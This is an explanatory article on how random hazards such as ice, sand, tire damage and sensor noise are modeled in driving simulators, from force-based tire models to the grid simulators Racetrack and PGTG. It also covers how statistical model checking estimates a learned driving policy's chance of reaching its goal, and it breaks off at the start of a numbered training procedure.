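# Random hazards in driving simulators as tests of learned driving policies

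## How a simulated hazard reaches a driving policy

A driving simulator is a program that computes, many times per simulated second, where a car and the traffic around it will be next. Developers of self-driving cars train and test their software in simulators because failures on real roads are rare and collecting them is dangerous. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety through road testing alone.

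A driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that converts observations into steering, throttle and braking commands. Its input may be raw camera pixels or a list of positions and speeds from a separate perception system. The policy learns in simulation, where most roads are dry and most cars are intact. A hazard is a feature of the simulated road or car, such as ice or a burst tire, that changes the usual effect of a command. Researchers test a policy with random hazards that were absent from its training to measure how much of its skill depends on the training conditions.

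### One step of a simulator

The standard description of such a simulator is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward for each step, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, adjusting the network so that its actions collect as much total reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

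*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator whose main loop fits in two lines of code. In the first, an observation function extracts what the car can perceive from the state, and the policy maps that observation to an action. In the second, a function named "step" takes the state and the action and returns the next state. The state holds the position, rotation, velocity and size of every road user, the colors of the traffic lights, the road and lane boundaries, and the possible routes. It has no entry for the road surface. The observation function can hide part of the state from the policy, which makes the process partially observable.

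Suppose a car travels at 16 m/s and the policy outputs a braking command of 5 m/s². On a dry road, the speed after a 0.1 s step is 15.5 m/s. To simulate ice, a designer can set the next speed to 15.5 m/s with probability 0.9 and to 16 m/s, as if the brakes had no effect, with probability 0.1. Simulators that move a car across a grid of cells can define hazards this way. A simulator with continuous physics often computes a single next state, to which P assigns probability 1. The randomness then comes from inputs the designer samples, such as the position of an icy patch or the size of a steering error.

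### Four places where a hazard can enter

With a little more notation, one pass through the loop shows where things can go wrong:

o = h(s),  a = π(o),  s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a + d, μ, θ)

Here h is the observation function, π the policy, d an error added to the command, μ the road's grip, and θ the car's parameters, such as its mass and tire stiffness.

A hazard in the observation changes h. With sensor noise, for example, the car and the road behave as before, but the policy responds to inaccurate information about them. Chakra warns that small perception errors can cause catastrophic failures in planning and control because the system is non-linear. The designer can also help the policy by adding a surface input to the observation, either a label for the road surface or a preview of the friction ahead.

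A hazard in the action changes how the car carries out the policy's command. For example, the policy asks for two degrees of steering and the wheels turn three, or the command arrives late. Engineers sometimes corrupt a sensor, a computation or an actuator on purpose to see how the driving system responds. This is called fault injection.

Ice, snow and sand change the friction coefficient μ, so the command reaches the wheels intact but the road can't supply the force it calls for. In the equations of *SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that computes forces at each wheel, the road condition always affects the next state, but it is part of the observation only for controllers that receive physical inputs. A policy without those inputs has to infer the ice from how the car moves.

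Damage and loading change θ. A heavier car with the same engine accelerates more slowly, and a car with one flat tire may pull to one side even on a good road.

Two hazards can look the same at first but require different responses. For example, a car approaching an obstacle might slow at half the rate the policy requested, either because its brakes are weak or because the road is slippery. If the brakes are weak, the tires still have spare grip and the policy can steer around the obstacle. If the road is slippery, swerving fails too, because braking and steering rely on the same limited grip.

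### Drawn at every step or once per episode

An episode is one run of the simulator, from the start until the car reaches its goal, fails or runs out of time. A designer can draw a random hazard at every step, or draw it once and hold it for the whole episode. These methods make very different tests, even when the stated probability is the same. In 200-step episodes, a 1% chance of ice at each step puts at least one icy step into about 87% of episodes (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), while a 1% chance per episode puts ice into only 1% of them.

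The timing also changes what a policy can do about the hazard. Suppose a steering error turns the car by about one degree per step. If each error is independent of the last, left and right errors partly cancel, and the car is typically about 10 degrees off course after 100 uncorrected steps, because the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. An error drawn once and then held constant adds up to about 100 degrees over the same steps. But the constant error is much easier to correct, because the policy can detect it in the first few steps and steer against it from then on, whereas past steps contain no information about the next independent error.

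When the simulator keeps a hidden friction value constant for a whole episode, the current observation no longer contains everything relevant to the future. Earlier observations help, but a policy without memory cannot use them directly.

A disturbance is any change to the car's observations, actions or motion that the policy did not choose. It is unmodeled if it was absent from the simulator in which the policy trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for doing well under the transition rule of its training simulator. If that rule always lets the car stop within 13 m, training gives a policy that starts braking 14 m from an obstacle no reason to brake earlier. Whether a disturbance is unmodeled can be a matter of degree. Zhu and colleagues trained some of their policies on surfaces with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and above, then tested them at values down to 0.05, so those policies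 had trained on slippery roads but not on the most slippery ones in the test.

### Grip, stopping and cornering

The friction coefficient μ is the largest tire force the road allows, divided by the load on the tire. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller instead use μ for the ratio of horizontal force to load at any moment and call its maximum, which limits the car, the friction potential.

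A tire can push along the direction in which it rolls (Fx, for braking and acceleration) and across it (Fy, for cornering). The limit applies to the two together:

√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μFz

where Fz is the load on the tire. On a plot of Fx against Fy the permitted forces fill a circle of radius μFz, hence the name friction circle. Suppose the policy requests braking worth 0.4 of the load and cornering worth 0.3. The combined demand is 0.5. With μ = 1 the tire delivers all of it. With μ = 0.18 the demand lies far outside the circle, and a simulator that shrinks both parts in proportion, as SceneFactory-3D does, delivers 0.144 of braking and 0.108 of cornering. The policy gets 36% of each.

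Two useful formulas follow. A car of mass m presses on a level road with a force of mg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so its tires can brake it with at most μmg. Divide by the mass and the largest deceleration is μg. A car that slows steadily at that rate from speed v stops after

d = v²/(2μg)

From 16 m/s (58 km/h), the formula gives a stopping distance of about 13 m at μ = 1 and about 73 m at μ = 0.18. Mass cancels out, so a heavier car does not stop sooner on ice. The formula assumes that every tire brakes at its friction limit from the first instant. A 0.1 s delay before braking would add 1.6 m.

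Zhu and colleagues ran their simulated car onto each test surface at 16 m/s and braked fully, with no policy in control. It stopped in 12.5 m at μ = 1 and 66.5 m at μ = 0.18. Both distances are slightly shorter than the formula gives because the car's model multiplies the road's friction coefficient by a tire factor of 1.05 and includes air drag.

For cornering, a car on a curve of radius R needs a sideways force of mv²/R. Setting this equal to μmg gives the highest speed at which the car can hold the curve:

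v = √(μgR)

A car can take a curve of 50 m radius at up to about 22 m/s when μ = 1 and 9.4 m/s when μ = 0.18. Maximum cornering speed falls only with the square root of grip, so it changes by a smaller factor than stopping distance does, but the two effects compound. A car that enters this curve at 16 m/s on the slippery surface cannot follow an arc tighter than about 145 m in radius, and any braking in the curve widens the arc further. If the approach is just as slippery, the car has to begin braking about 47 m before the curve to enter it at 9.4 m/s. A policy that detects the ice only when the car starts to slide has already driven through that distance.

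### Friction on real roads

Measurements from real vehicles show how slippery a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.18 is. Müller and Müller made 2,080 emergency stops at 32 points on a route through and around Berlin, over 14 months, on summer and winter tires. They braked hard enough to activate the anti-lock system, averaged the deceleration over half a second and divided it by g. Svendenius (2007), in *Validation of the Brush Model towards VTI-measurement data recorded in Arjeplog 2006*, analyzed measurements from a truck that braked a single test wheel until it locked, on snow and ice at a Swedish proving ground. The wet-asphalt values come from earlier tests at another Swedish site. The third column shows the result of the stopping formula for each range.

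| Surface and tire | Measured μ | Stop from 16 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | 12–20 m | Müller and Müller |
| Dry concrete | 0.67–0.99 | 13–19 m | Müller and Müller |
| Dry cobblestone | 0.53–0.85 | 15–25 m | Müller and Müller |
| Dry, moist and wet roads together | 0.5–1.05 | 12–26 m | Müller and Müller |
| Wet asphalt, winter tire | 0.98–1.05 | 12–13 m | Svendenius |
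| Snow, studded tire | 0.51 | 26 m | Svendenius |
| Snow, winter tire | 0.40–0.41 | 32–33 m | Svendenius |
| Snow, summer tire | 0.26 | 50 m | Svendenius |
| Ice, studded tire | 0.16 | 82 m | Svendenius |
| Ice, winter tire | 0.08–0.10 | 130–167 m | Svendenius |
| Ice, summer tire | 0.08 | about 169 m | Svendenius |

A friction coefficient of 0.18 is close to that of a studded tire on ice and well below any of the snow values. The tire matters nearly as much as the weather. Studs doubled the grip on ice, and on snow the summer tire had about half the grip of the studded one. "Snow" or "ice" is therefore a poor specification for a simulated hazard unless the designer also states a coefficient.

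These numbers may not be reliable to the second decimal place. Wet asphalt in the Swedish tests gripped as well as the best dry asphalt around Berlin, yet Müller and Müller found considerably lower maxima on moist and wet roads than on dry ones, so the particular pavement and test method must affect the results considerably. NCHRP Web Document 53 (2002), from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program in the United States, describes a comparison in which different testing devices disagreed by as much as 50%. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) gives 0.10 as the usual figure for a locked wheel sliding on ice, but notes that three years of winter road tests showed large percentage variations. Drawing the coefficient for ice from a range therefore matches the measurements better than fixing a single value.

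### Why some simulators cannot show a skid

Many fast simulators contain no friction coefficient at all. They move cars by kinematic rules, which describe motion without computing the forces behind it. The most common is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. *Using Buckingham's π Theorem for Multi-System Learning Transfer* (2023) gives a compact version:

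ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = v tan(δ)/l,  v̇ = a

The dots denote rates of change, x and y the position, θ the heading (no longer the car's parameters), δ the steering angle, l the distance between the axles and a the commanded acceleration. The speed changes at exactly the rate the policy commands, and the heading changes at a rate that depends only on speed and steering. In a skid, the car moves in a direction its wheels do not point, or slows less than commanded because the road lacks grip. These equations have no term for either, so painting the simulated road white and labeling it ice would not change how the car corners.

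Waymax offers a bicycle model of this kind. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) gives its position update, which uses the current velocity and the commanded acceleration but no information about the road. *GPUDrive* (2024), a simulator for very large training runs, also moves its agents with a kinematic bicycle model. The alternative in Waymax is the delta rule, in which the simulator applies a change of position and heading output by the policy. *EasyChauffeur* (2024) points out that the delta rule applies this change even if a real car couldn't make it, so a vehicle can teleport or spin on the spot.

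Waymax checks for infeasible motion, but the check does not substitute for a friction model. It flags a step when the acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or the curvature of the path exceeds 0.3 per meter, limits that Fu and colleagues took from recorded driving. The two limits apply separately and do not depend on the road surface. At 16 m/s, a path with a curvature of 0.3 per meter would pass, even though it would need a sideways acceleration of about 77 m/s², nearly eight times gravity.

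Kinematic simulators can still add noise to observations or actions. Waymax also lets users supply their own dynamics model, so a user could add a tire model. Without one, the experimenter has to prescribe the effect of reduced grip, such as a cap on braking, and the experiment then tests how the policy responds to that cap.

A force-based simulator instead calculates forces first and derives the car's motion from them. At each small time step, it computes the load on a tire and the tire's slip, which is how far its motion departs from free rolling. It converts the slip into a force, limits that force by the friction circle, and adds up the forces to find how the car's body accelerates. When μ is lowered, the skid results from this calculation. Zhu and colleagues classify CARLA, a widely used open simulator with triggers for local friction, as an environment that computes motion through a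 physics engine.

The simpler rule is appealing largely because it is fast. *SceneFactory* (2026), which introduced the flat-road predecessor of SceneFactory-3D, cites a peak of 2.3 million agent-steps per second for GPUDrive on one graphics card. This advantage may be shrinking. SceneFactory-3D reached 1.71 million vehicle-steps per second with tire forces, but on a different card, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

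A force-based simulator can reproduce a skid only as accurately as its tire model allows. According to NCHRP, friction on dry and wet roads peaks at 10 to 20% wheel slip, then gradually declines as the wheel approaches lock-up. SceneFactory-3D leaves out that decline, so a sliding tire keeps all its grip. On snow, it may instead underestimate grip, since Svendenius found that friction for the winter and studded tires kept increasing at higher slip.

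### Randomization, adversaries and adaptation

A policy π has an average total reward J(π, p) under physical conditions p, such as a friction coefficient or the mass of the car. The common methods for making a policy robust differ mainly in how they treat p.

Domain randomization trains the policy in a simulator that draws p at random, usually once per episode, and maximizes the average of J(π, p) over those draws. It requires no change to the policy and is easy to run in parallel. However, the designer has to choose the range of p, and a policy with no memory and no input about the road surface must drive the same way across that whole range, which can mean driving too slowly on dry roads or too fast on ice. Rare conditions also have little effect on the average.

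Adversarial training replaces randomly drawn disturbances with ones chosen by a second optimizer, which tries to minimize J within limits set by the designer while the policy learns to maximize it. The aim is good performance in the worst permitted case. The results depend mostly on these limits, because an adversary that is too strong can make the task impossible or teach the policy extreme caution, while one that is too weak finds only what ordinary noise would have found.

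An online adaptation system does part of its work while the car is driving. It compares recent commands with the motion that followed, infers p or a compact summary of it, and passes the estimate to the policy or adjusts the controller. Zhu and colleagues treat both randomized training and policies that receive given or inferred physical parameters as established tools. Grip is difficult to infer because gentle driving may reveal nothing about it. When Zhu and colleagues had a simulated car correct a 0.6 m sideways offset at 17 m/s, its path was bit-for-bit identical for every friction coefficient from 0.12 upward, because the maneuver never reached the limit of the friction circle. At 0.05, the same correction took the car out of its lane.

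They caution that this is a property of their implementation, and the Swedish measurements suggest that real tires give earlier warning. The winter tire's stiffness, roughly the force it builds up per unit of slip before it reaches its limit, was 27.6 on wet asphalt, 13.6 on snow and 6.3 on ice, relative to a load of 4 kN. A real car could in principle detect the change while still well below its grip limit, although the ice readings varied so much that Svendenius found them hard to evaluate.

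## Ice, sand and broken road in the grid simulators Racetrack and PGTG

The simplest driving simulators with random hazards don't compute forces. The car moves from cell to cell on a grid, and the designer sets the probability that a command fails. Racetrack, an established benchmark in planning research, has one such probability. PGTG (Procedurally Generated Grid-Based Traffic Gym) builds on Racetrack and adds traffic, random maps and three kinds of bad road.

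### Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. The car has a position and a velocity, each a pair of whole numbers, and the velocity is how many cells the car moves along each axis per step. Under the rules in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020), the car starts on a random cell of the start line with zero velocity. At each step the policy chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or +1 along each axis, which makes nine possible actions. The simulator adds the acceleration to the velocity and moves the car in a straight line to its new cell. The car crashes if it hits a wall anywhere along that line or leaves the map. It wins by stopping on the goal line or driving through it.

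Momentum makes the simulation resemble driving. A car at speed 5 that brakes at every step covers 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 cells, so it needs 10 cells to stop.

The random element is a noise probability p. The research project Perspicuous Computing, in *Racetrack Variants*, defines it as the chance that the simulator ignores the chosen action and the car keeps its previous velocity:

v′ = v + a with probability 1 − p
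v′ = v with probability p

Baier, Christakis and colleagues (2020), in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, treat this noise as a model of a slippery road. In their setting, a good policy is as likely as possible to reach the goal and crashes as rarely as possible. A policy's goal probability is the chance that it reaches its goal without failing, given the simulator's randomness.

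An illustrative example shows how strongly p, the probability that a braking command fails, affects the chance of stopping in time. A car moving at speed 5 has 15 free cells before a wall and brakes at every step. Each failed command adds as many cells to its stopping distance as its current speed, and it has five cells to spare. The car stops in time with a probability of 92% when p = 0.1 and 18% when p = 0.5. A policy trained at the lower value could reasonably start braking 15 cells from the wall, but doing so on the more slippery road would lead to a crash in about four of five attempts.

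This noise does not affect a coasting car, because ignoring a choice of zero acceleration changes nothing. Real ice is a little similar, since a car that neither brakes nor turns can cross it without incident. On a real road, though, gentle braking or turning is more likely to succeed than hard, and Racetrack has only one size of acceleration in each direction.

### Surfaces, engines and fuel

Perspicuous Computing also describes a version of Racetrack in which the track can be tarmac, sand or ice. The surfaces differ only in their noise values, which determine how often the policy's commands fail. This version also offers several engines, which set the car's minimum and maximum speed and the bounds on its acceleration, and fuel tanks of different sizes.

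These options interact with the noise. An engine with a wider acceleration range lets the policy slow the car by two units in one step, so fewer commands have to succeed before the car stops. A small tank can rule out a longer but safer route. *Components in Probabilistic Systems* (2020), which studies when a component is suitable for use in a larger system, used this version as an experiment. The experiment concerns the choice of car, so it reveals little about how a learned policy performs on an unfamiliar surface.

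In an older simulator of the same family, the Racetrack experiment of *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the car's reliability depends on how it is driven. The learner can tune the car's aerodynamic profile and engine as well as its driving. Boosting the engine improves performance but makes failure more likely. The state includes the pressure on the engine, and a driver who demands more performance also raises the chance of a breakdown. To combine the settings, the simulator multiplies the transition probabilities of the stability and engine components. If the first gives the intended result with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.95, both do so with probability 0.855.

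### The cells of PGTG

Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, kept Racetrack's grid, its whole-number velocity and its nine actions. They took the choice of route away from the policy. A route-finding algorithm marks the way with subgoals, and the policy only has to drive there without an accident. Other cars keep to the right lane at speed 1 and turn at random at intersections. The simulator assembles each map from tiles of 9 × 9 cells, of which there are 16 kinds, and scatters hazard cells over them. The designer sets how much ice, sand and broken road appears, and also the probability that each takes effect. The PGTG documentation lists these defaults:

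| Cell | Chance per cell crossed | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.1 | The car moves in a random direction | One slide |
| Sand | 0.2 | The velocity drops to 0 | Until the car has accelerated again |
| Broken road | 0.1 | A tire goes flat and the speed cannot exceed 1 | The rest of the episode |

The ice rule takes one line as a transition probability. If a slide is equally likely to go in each of the eight directions, the chance that the car enters a neighboring cell c next is

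P(c) = (1 − p)·[c is the intended cell] + p/8

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.1, the car enters the intended cell with probability 0.9125 (a random slide can happen to go the right way) and each of the other seven with probability 0.0125.

PGTG applies the hazard of every cell the car enters during a step. For example, the car crosses four ice cells in a row without sliding with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, whether it takes one step at speed 4 or four steps at speed 1. Racetrack draws its noise once per step, so on the same patch the fast car would face one draw and the slow car four.

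Driving slowly over ice in PGTG therefore doesn't make a slide less likely, but it does help afterwards. After a slide, a car at speed 1 can choose a new action before the next cell, while a car at speed 4 must first complete the rest of its step and then needs another six cells to stop. Gros and colleagues show a case of this kind, in which noise on a single cell puts the agent in a critical situation, but it manages to avoid the oncoming traffic.

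Sand mostly just delays the car, unless it stops the car in the middle of an intersection. After a stop, the car needs four steps to get back to speed 4 and covers 10 cells in them, against 16 at a steady speed of 4, so it loses about a step and a half. Sand also brakes the car harder than the policy can, because it takes the car from any speed to zero at once. In the first release, sand always slowed the car, according to the version history in *ProcGrid Traffic Gym (pgtg)*, the simulator's page on the Python package index (PyPI). A policy could have learned to aim for a sand cell before a sharp corner. The next release made the probability of slowing adjustable, so training on sand is a different task in different versions. The developers gave the environment a new version number because the change affects reproducibility.

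The observation contains a separate map layer for ice, sand and broken road, so the policy has perfect information about any of these cells in view before the car reaches them. By default, the view covers only the 9 × 9 tile that the car is in, and ice just beyond the edge stays hidden until the car crosses into the next tile. The designer can instead choose a window centered on the car, but a window of the same size would show only four cells in each direction, and a car needs six to stop from speed 4.

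### Damage that lasts

A slide lasts only until the end of the step. It may leave the car heading for a wall, but the policy observes the new position and can plan from it as if it had steered the car there. A damaged tire, by contrast, changes the effect of every later action.

A car that damages a tire with 20 cells left to drive needs 20 more steps at speed 1, instead of 5 at speed 4. If a broken cell causes damage with probability 0.1, driving over it adds 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 steps on average. With only 4 cells left, the damage would add 3 steps, so the average delay would be 0.3 steps. A detour that adds one step is therefore worth taking 20 cells from the goal, but not 4 cells from it.

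If the tire is already flat, the broken cell does no further damage, and the car should drive straight over it at any distance from the goal. The best action for one car can therefore be wrong for another on the same cell with the same velocity and the same map in view. The state has to include an entry b for the tire, which is 0 when the tire is intact and 1 when it is flat. Once b is 1 it stays 1. While b is 0, it becomes 1 with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ, where r is the damage probability and m is the number of broken cells the car crosses in the step. In one example from Gros and colleagues, the car crosses two broken cells in one step, which would give a 19% chance of damage at the default setting.

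Without b, the process the policy faces is no longer Markov, because the probabilities of the next state depend on whether the car hit a broken cell perhaps 50 steps ago. The simulator has to keep this information internally, but the policy may not receive it. According to the PGTG documentation, the observation in an earlier release contains the position, the velocity, the visible map and, optionally, the direction of the next subgoal, but no entry for the tires.

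A policy could still infer the damage from the velocity, which a flat tire resets to zero at every step, according to the documentation. Sand or a deliberate stop would also produce a zero, but a car that accelerates on plain road and still has zero velocity at the next step must have a flat tire. A policy that remembers its last action and checks the surface could therefore detect the damage almost immediately. A policy without memory would have to choose the same action whether or not the tire was flat, and training would favor the action that did better on average.

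The reset also reconciles the documentation with the article, in which Gros and colleagues describe the damage as a speed limit of 1. If the velocity returns to zero and the policy then adds at most 1 in each direction, the car moves at most one cell in each direction per step. The descriptions still differ slightly, because a car with a speed limit keeps its velocity of 1 and needs two steps to reverse, while a car whose velocity resets can reverse at once.

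In both versions the damaged car is easier to keep off the walls than an intact one, because it can always stop before the next cell. PGTG's flat tire makes the car slow but easy to control, since it never pulls the car to one side, and the default rewards barely penalize slowness. Reaching the subgoals and the goal earns up to about 100 points in total, a crash loses 100, and standing still loses nothing unless the designer adds a penalty. The damage matters only because later rewards usually count for less in training and because the car spends longer among traffic. With a discount of 1% per step, for example, 15 extra steps would reduce the value of the final reward by 14%. Broken road in this form tests whether a policy plans ahead, but it is a weak test of whether the policy can control a damaged car.

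### What Gros and colleagues trained and tested

Gros and colleagues trained a neural network with Deep Q-Learning, in which the network estimates the total future reward of each of the nine actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The simulator generated a new map for every training episode. They started with small maps that had only straight road and no traffic, then gradually added other types of cell and other cars. Because the agent sees a window of fixed size and the maps consist of repeating tiles, it could train on maps as small as 3 × 3 tiles and later run on larger ones.

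They do not give the hazard probabilities used in training, the number of episodes, or how often the trained agent reached the goal. They studied whether a visualization helps people understand what a policy does in critical situations. They call a state critical if a crash will follow within a few steps unless one of the road users changes its velocity. The tool collects such states from many runs, shows where they cluster on the map, and marks steps where a hazard took effect or the car has damaged tires.

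Sixty-eight students took part in the user study. Half used the full tool and half used a simpler display of the same runs. They first classified seven given situations, deciding for instance whether an accident was avoidable, unavoidable or caused by noise. The group with the full tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The students then had 30 minutes to find an example of each class themselves. In this task, the group with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers and properly explained 90% of them, a 22% improvement over the other group. Both effects were significant at the 99% level.

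The study reports no measure of how robust the policy was, but its categories point to a difficulty in hazard tests. When a car crashes on ice, the slide may have caused the crash, or the policy may have been heading for the wall anyway. The first part of the study suggests that people find this hard to judge even with a good display. Experimenters could settle many of these cases by running the same policy from the same starting state with the same traffic, once with the slide and once without it, and checking whether the crash disappears. This is easy to arrange on a grid, provided that the random draws for the traffic are separate from those for the ice.

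In *PGTG*, Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues (2026) have since presented the simulator as a general benchmark for reinforcement learning and evaluated current training methods on it. They recommend it for research on exploration, safety and generalization. One of their arguments is that rewards for subgoals separate safety from exploration, because an agent that gets regular rewards along the route doesn't have to find a distant goal by chance, so its failures are better evidence of how well it drives.

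### Is a slide on a grid worth studying?

Baier and colleagues argue for starting with Racetrack and adding realism in steps, which they call working under laboratory conditions. The main advantage is that the probabilities are exact. A map of 3 × 3 tiles has 27 × 27 = 729 cells. If the speed stays at 4 or below in each direction, there are 81 possible velocities and so at most 59,049 states, or twice as many with an entry for the tire. A computer can go through all of these and calculate the goal probability from each, both for the trained policy and for the best possible one. This comparison with a provably optimal policy, which Baier and colleagues point to for small cases, makes a failure rate much easier to interpret. A policy that reaches the goal in 85% of runs is nearly perfect if the optimum is 86%, but poor if the optimum is 99%. Force-based simulators rarely offer such a reference.

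The runs also take little compute, since each step needs a few additions and a check of each cell on the path. An experimenter can change a single probability without changing anything else. Baier and colleagues also report attempts to prove, for each cell, that a car starting there and controlled by a given network will eventually reach the goal.

Part of this advantage disappears once there is traffic. Gros and colleagues note that the number of states in PGTG grows exponentially with the number of road users. If each additional car can be on any of the 729 cells, adding five cars increases the number of states from 59,049 to more than 10¹⁹. Exact calculation is then infeasible, so researchers have to estimate the goal probability from samples.

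The objection to grid hazards is that nothing in them behaves like a tire. On a real road with a friction coefficient of 0.18, a driver who brakes fully gets a weak but steady deceleration. On the grid, the same driver gets full braking in some steps and none in others. It is tempting to think that a suitable noise probability would make up for this, but a short calculation shows that it can't. In Racetrack, a braking command at speed u fails p/(1 − p) times on average before it succeeds, and each failure costs u cells, so the average stopping distance from speed v is

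v(v − 1)/2 + [p/(1 − p)] · v(v + 1)/2

With p = 0.75, a stop from speed 5 takes 55 cells on average instead of 10, an increase by a factor of 5.5. The stopping formula gives nearly the same increase, a factor of 5.6, when μ drops from 1 to 0.18. From speed 2, however, the same noise raises the average from 1 cell to 10, a factor of 10. Friction multiplies the stopping distance by the same factor at every speed, so a noise probability that matches it at one speed is badly wrong at another.

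Another problem is that braking commands fail independently at each step. With p = 0.1, the chance that five in a row all fail is one in 100,000. On an icy road, the same ice weakens all five, so long runs of failure are far more common than independent noise implies. In PGTG, slowing down on ice doesn't make a slide less likely, whereas on a real curve a low enough speed prevents it. A policy trained in PGTG still has some reason to slow down on ice, because a slow car recovers from a slide more easily, but it cannot learn that slowing down prevents the slide.

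Baier and colleagues concede that Racetrack is a toy example, arguably very far from the true challenges of automated driving. They want to remove simplifications such as the lack of traffic, the full view of the map and the absence of continuous dynamics. PGTG deals with the first two, but simulating tire forces would require continuous dynamics.

Grid simulators don't model tire forces, so they can't support any claim about how a car handles on ice. This matters much less for claims about decisions under known odds, such as whether a training method produces policies that avoid broken road early in a route and accept it near the end. Adding tire forces to such a test would mostly increase computing time, and a grid lets researchers calculate the right answer.

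Gros and colleagues trained their agent with the hazards switched on, so ice and broken road were part of its training environment rather than unmodeled disturbances. Using PGTG to test how an agent handles unexpected ice would only require setting the ice probability to zero during training and above zero afterwards. Baier and colleagues describe a similar experiment in Racetrack. A trained network drove on a far more slippery track than the one it had learned on, and statistical estimates of its probability of reaching the goal from each cell showed where it had trouble.

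## Estimating the chance of failure and retraining where it is high

When a simulator has too many states for an exact calculation, researchers estimate how likely a policy is to reach the goal by running it many times and counting how often it succeeds. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, turned this into a systematic method and applied it to Racetrack policies. Two later methods use such estimates during training to decide where a policy needs more practice.

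### How many runs an estimate needs

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a trained policy π makes that choice in every state, the next state depends only on the current state and chance:

P_π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

A process of this kind is a Markov chain. Suppose the policy always brakes when the car enters a certain cell at speed 5, and 20% of commands fail. The car then leaves the cell at speed 4 with probability 0.8 and at speed 5 with probability 0.2. From any given start, the chain reaches the goal with a fixed probability q, even if nobody can calculate it.

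To estimate q, a program simulates n independent runs from that start and takes the fraction that reach the goal, written q̂. The program only has to ask the network for an action at each step, so it can treat the network as a black box. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent outcomes, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

If the right-hand side is to be at most δ, the number of runs must satisfy

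n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Gros and colleagues used an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs for each starting state. An error of 0.05 would need only about 740 runs. Changing the confidence affects the number of runs much less than changing the error. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the error at 0.01 increases the number only to about 26,500.

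The formula includes neither the number of states nor the size of the network. Gros and colleagues checked this by dividing one map into finer and finer cells, until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell barely changed, although each run took longer because the car had more cells to cross.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the policy succeeds about half the time. A common approximation, n ≈ 1.96²·q(1 − q)/ε², uses the actual goal probability q. For an error of 0.01, it gives about 9,600 runs at q = 0.5, 3,500 at q = 0.9 and 380 at q = 0.99. The experiments also needed few runs for well-trained policies and for barely trained ones, which crashed almost every time. Policies in between needed the most runs.

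If a policy's failure rate is p, the chance that it never fails in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. If a policy never fails in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n. The true rate could be zero or one in 1,100. A single failure in the same 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

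### A good average with a bad corner

Developers usually monitor training by the average reward per episode. On a map with 100 start cells, where reaching the goal earns 100 and a crash earns −50, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 from every cell has an average undiscounted reward of 92.5. If its probability of success is 0.95 from 99 cells but only 0.1 from the last one, the average is 91.2. A car that starts in the last cell then crashes nine times out of ten, but the 1.3-point difference in average reward is easy to miss in the fluctuations of a training curve.

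Gros and colleagues found a case like this on Barto-big, a Racetrack map of 30 × 33 cells. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward and the goal probability over the whole map both rose slightly, but the goal probability in an area near the start line fell below 0.25. A developer who kept the policy with the highest reward would have picked the one with this defect.

Reward can also favor the wrong policy when there is no bad corner. With a discount of 1% per step, a policy that needs 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 70 points, if its crashes also come at step 20. A policy that needs 60 steps and succeeds 99% of the time earns about 54. Training would favor the first policy, even though it crashes ten times as often. Raising the penalty for a crash to correct this could create another problem, since Gros and colleagues report that policies trained with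 higher penalties tended to stand still or drive in circles.

### What the maps revealed

The method's basic output is a heat map of the estimated probability of reaching the goal, or of crashing, from each cell when the car starts at rest. In the main experiments, 20% of commands failed in both training and testing. On the smallest map, Barto-small, the best policy's crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On Barto-big and a third map, Ring, it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the track. Risk generally grew with distance from the goal, as expected, since each extra step is another chance for a command to fail. A left turn shortly before the goal of Barto-small also stood out as risky.

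A stress test on Barto-big comes closest to testing an unmodeled hazard. Gros and colleagues ran the policy trained at 20% noise at 50% noise, without retraining. They also computed the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve at 50%. Even the best policy could not be certain of reaching the goal, but the trained policy matched it only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere.

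On Ring, the heat map showed that the policy had never learned to drive in the upper part of the map. Every training episode had begun on the start line, and the policy first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, by the lower of two routes. It kept to that route from then on. Starting episodes from random cells removed this gap in the training. Such a gap matters more on a slippery road, where a few failed commands can carry the car into areas the policy would not otherwise enter.

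### Evaluation stages

A heat map already identifies the places where more training would help. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, used it to steer the training automatically. On Racetrack the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the policy in the usual way for 10,000 episodes, each from a random free cell with the car at rest.
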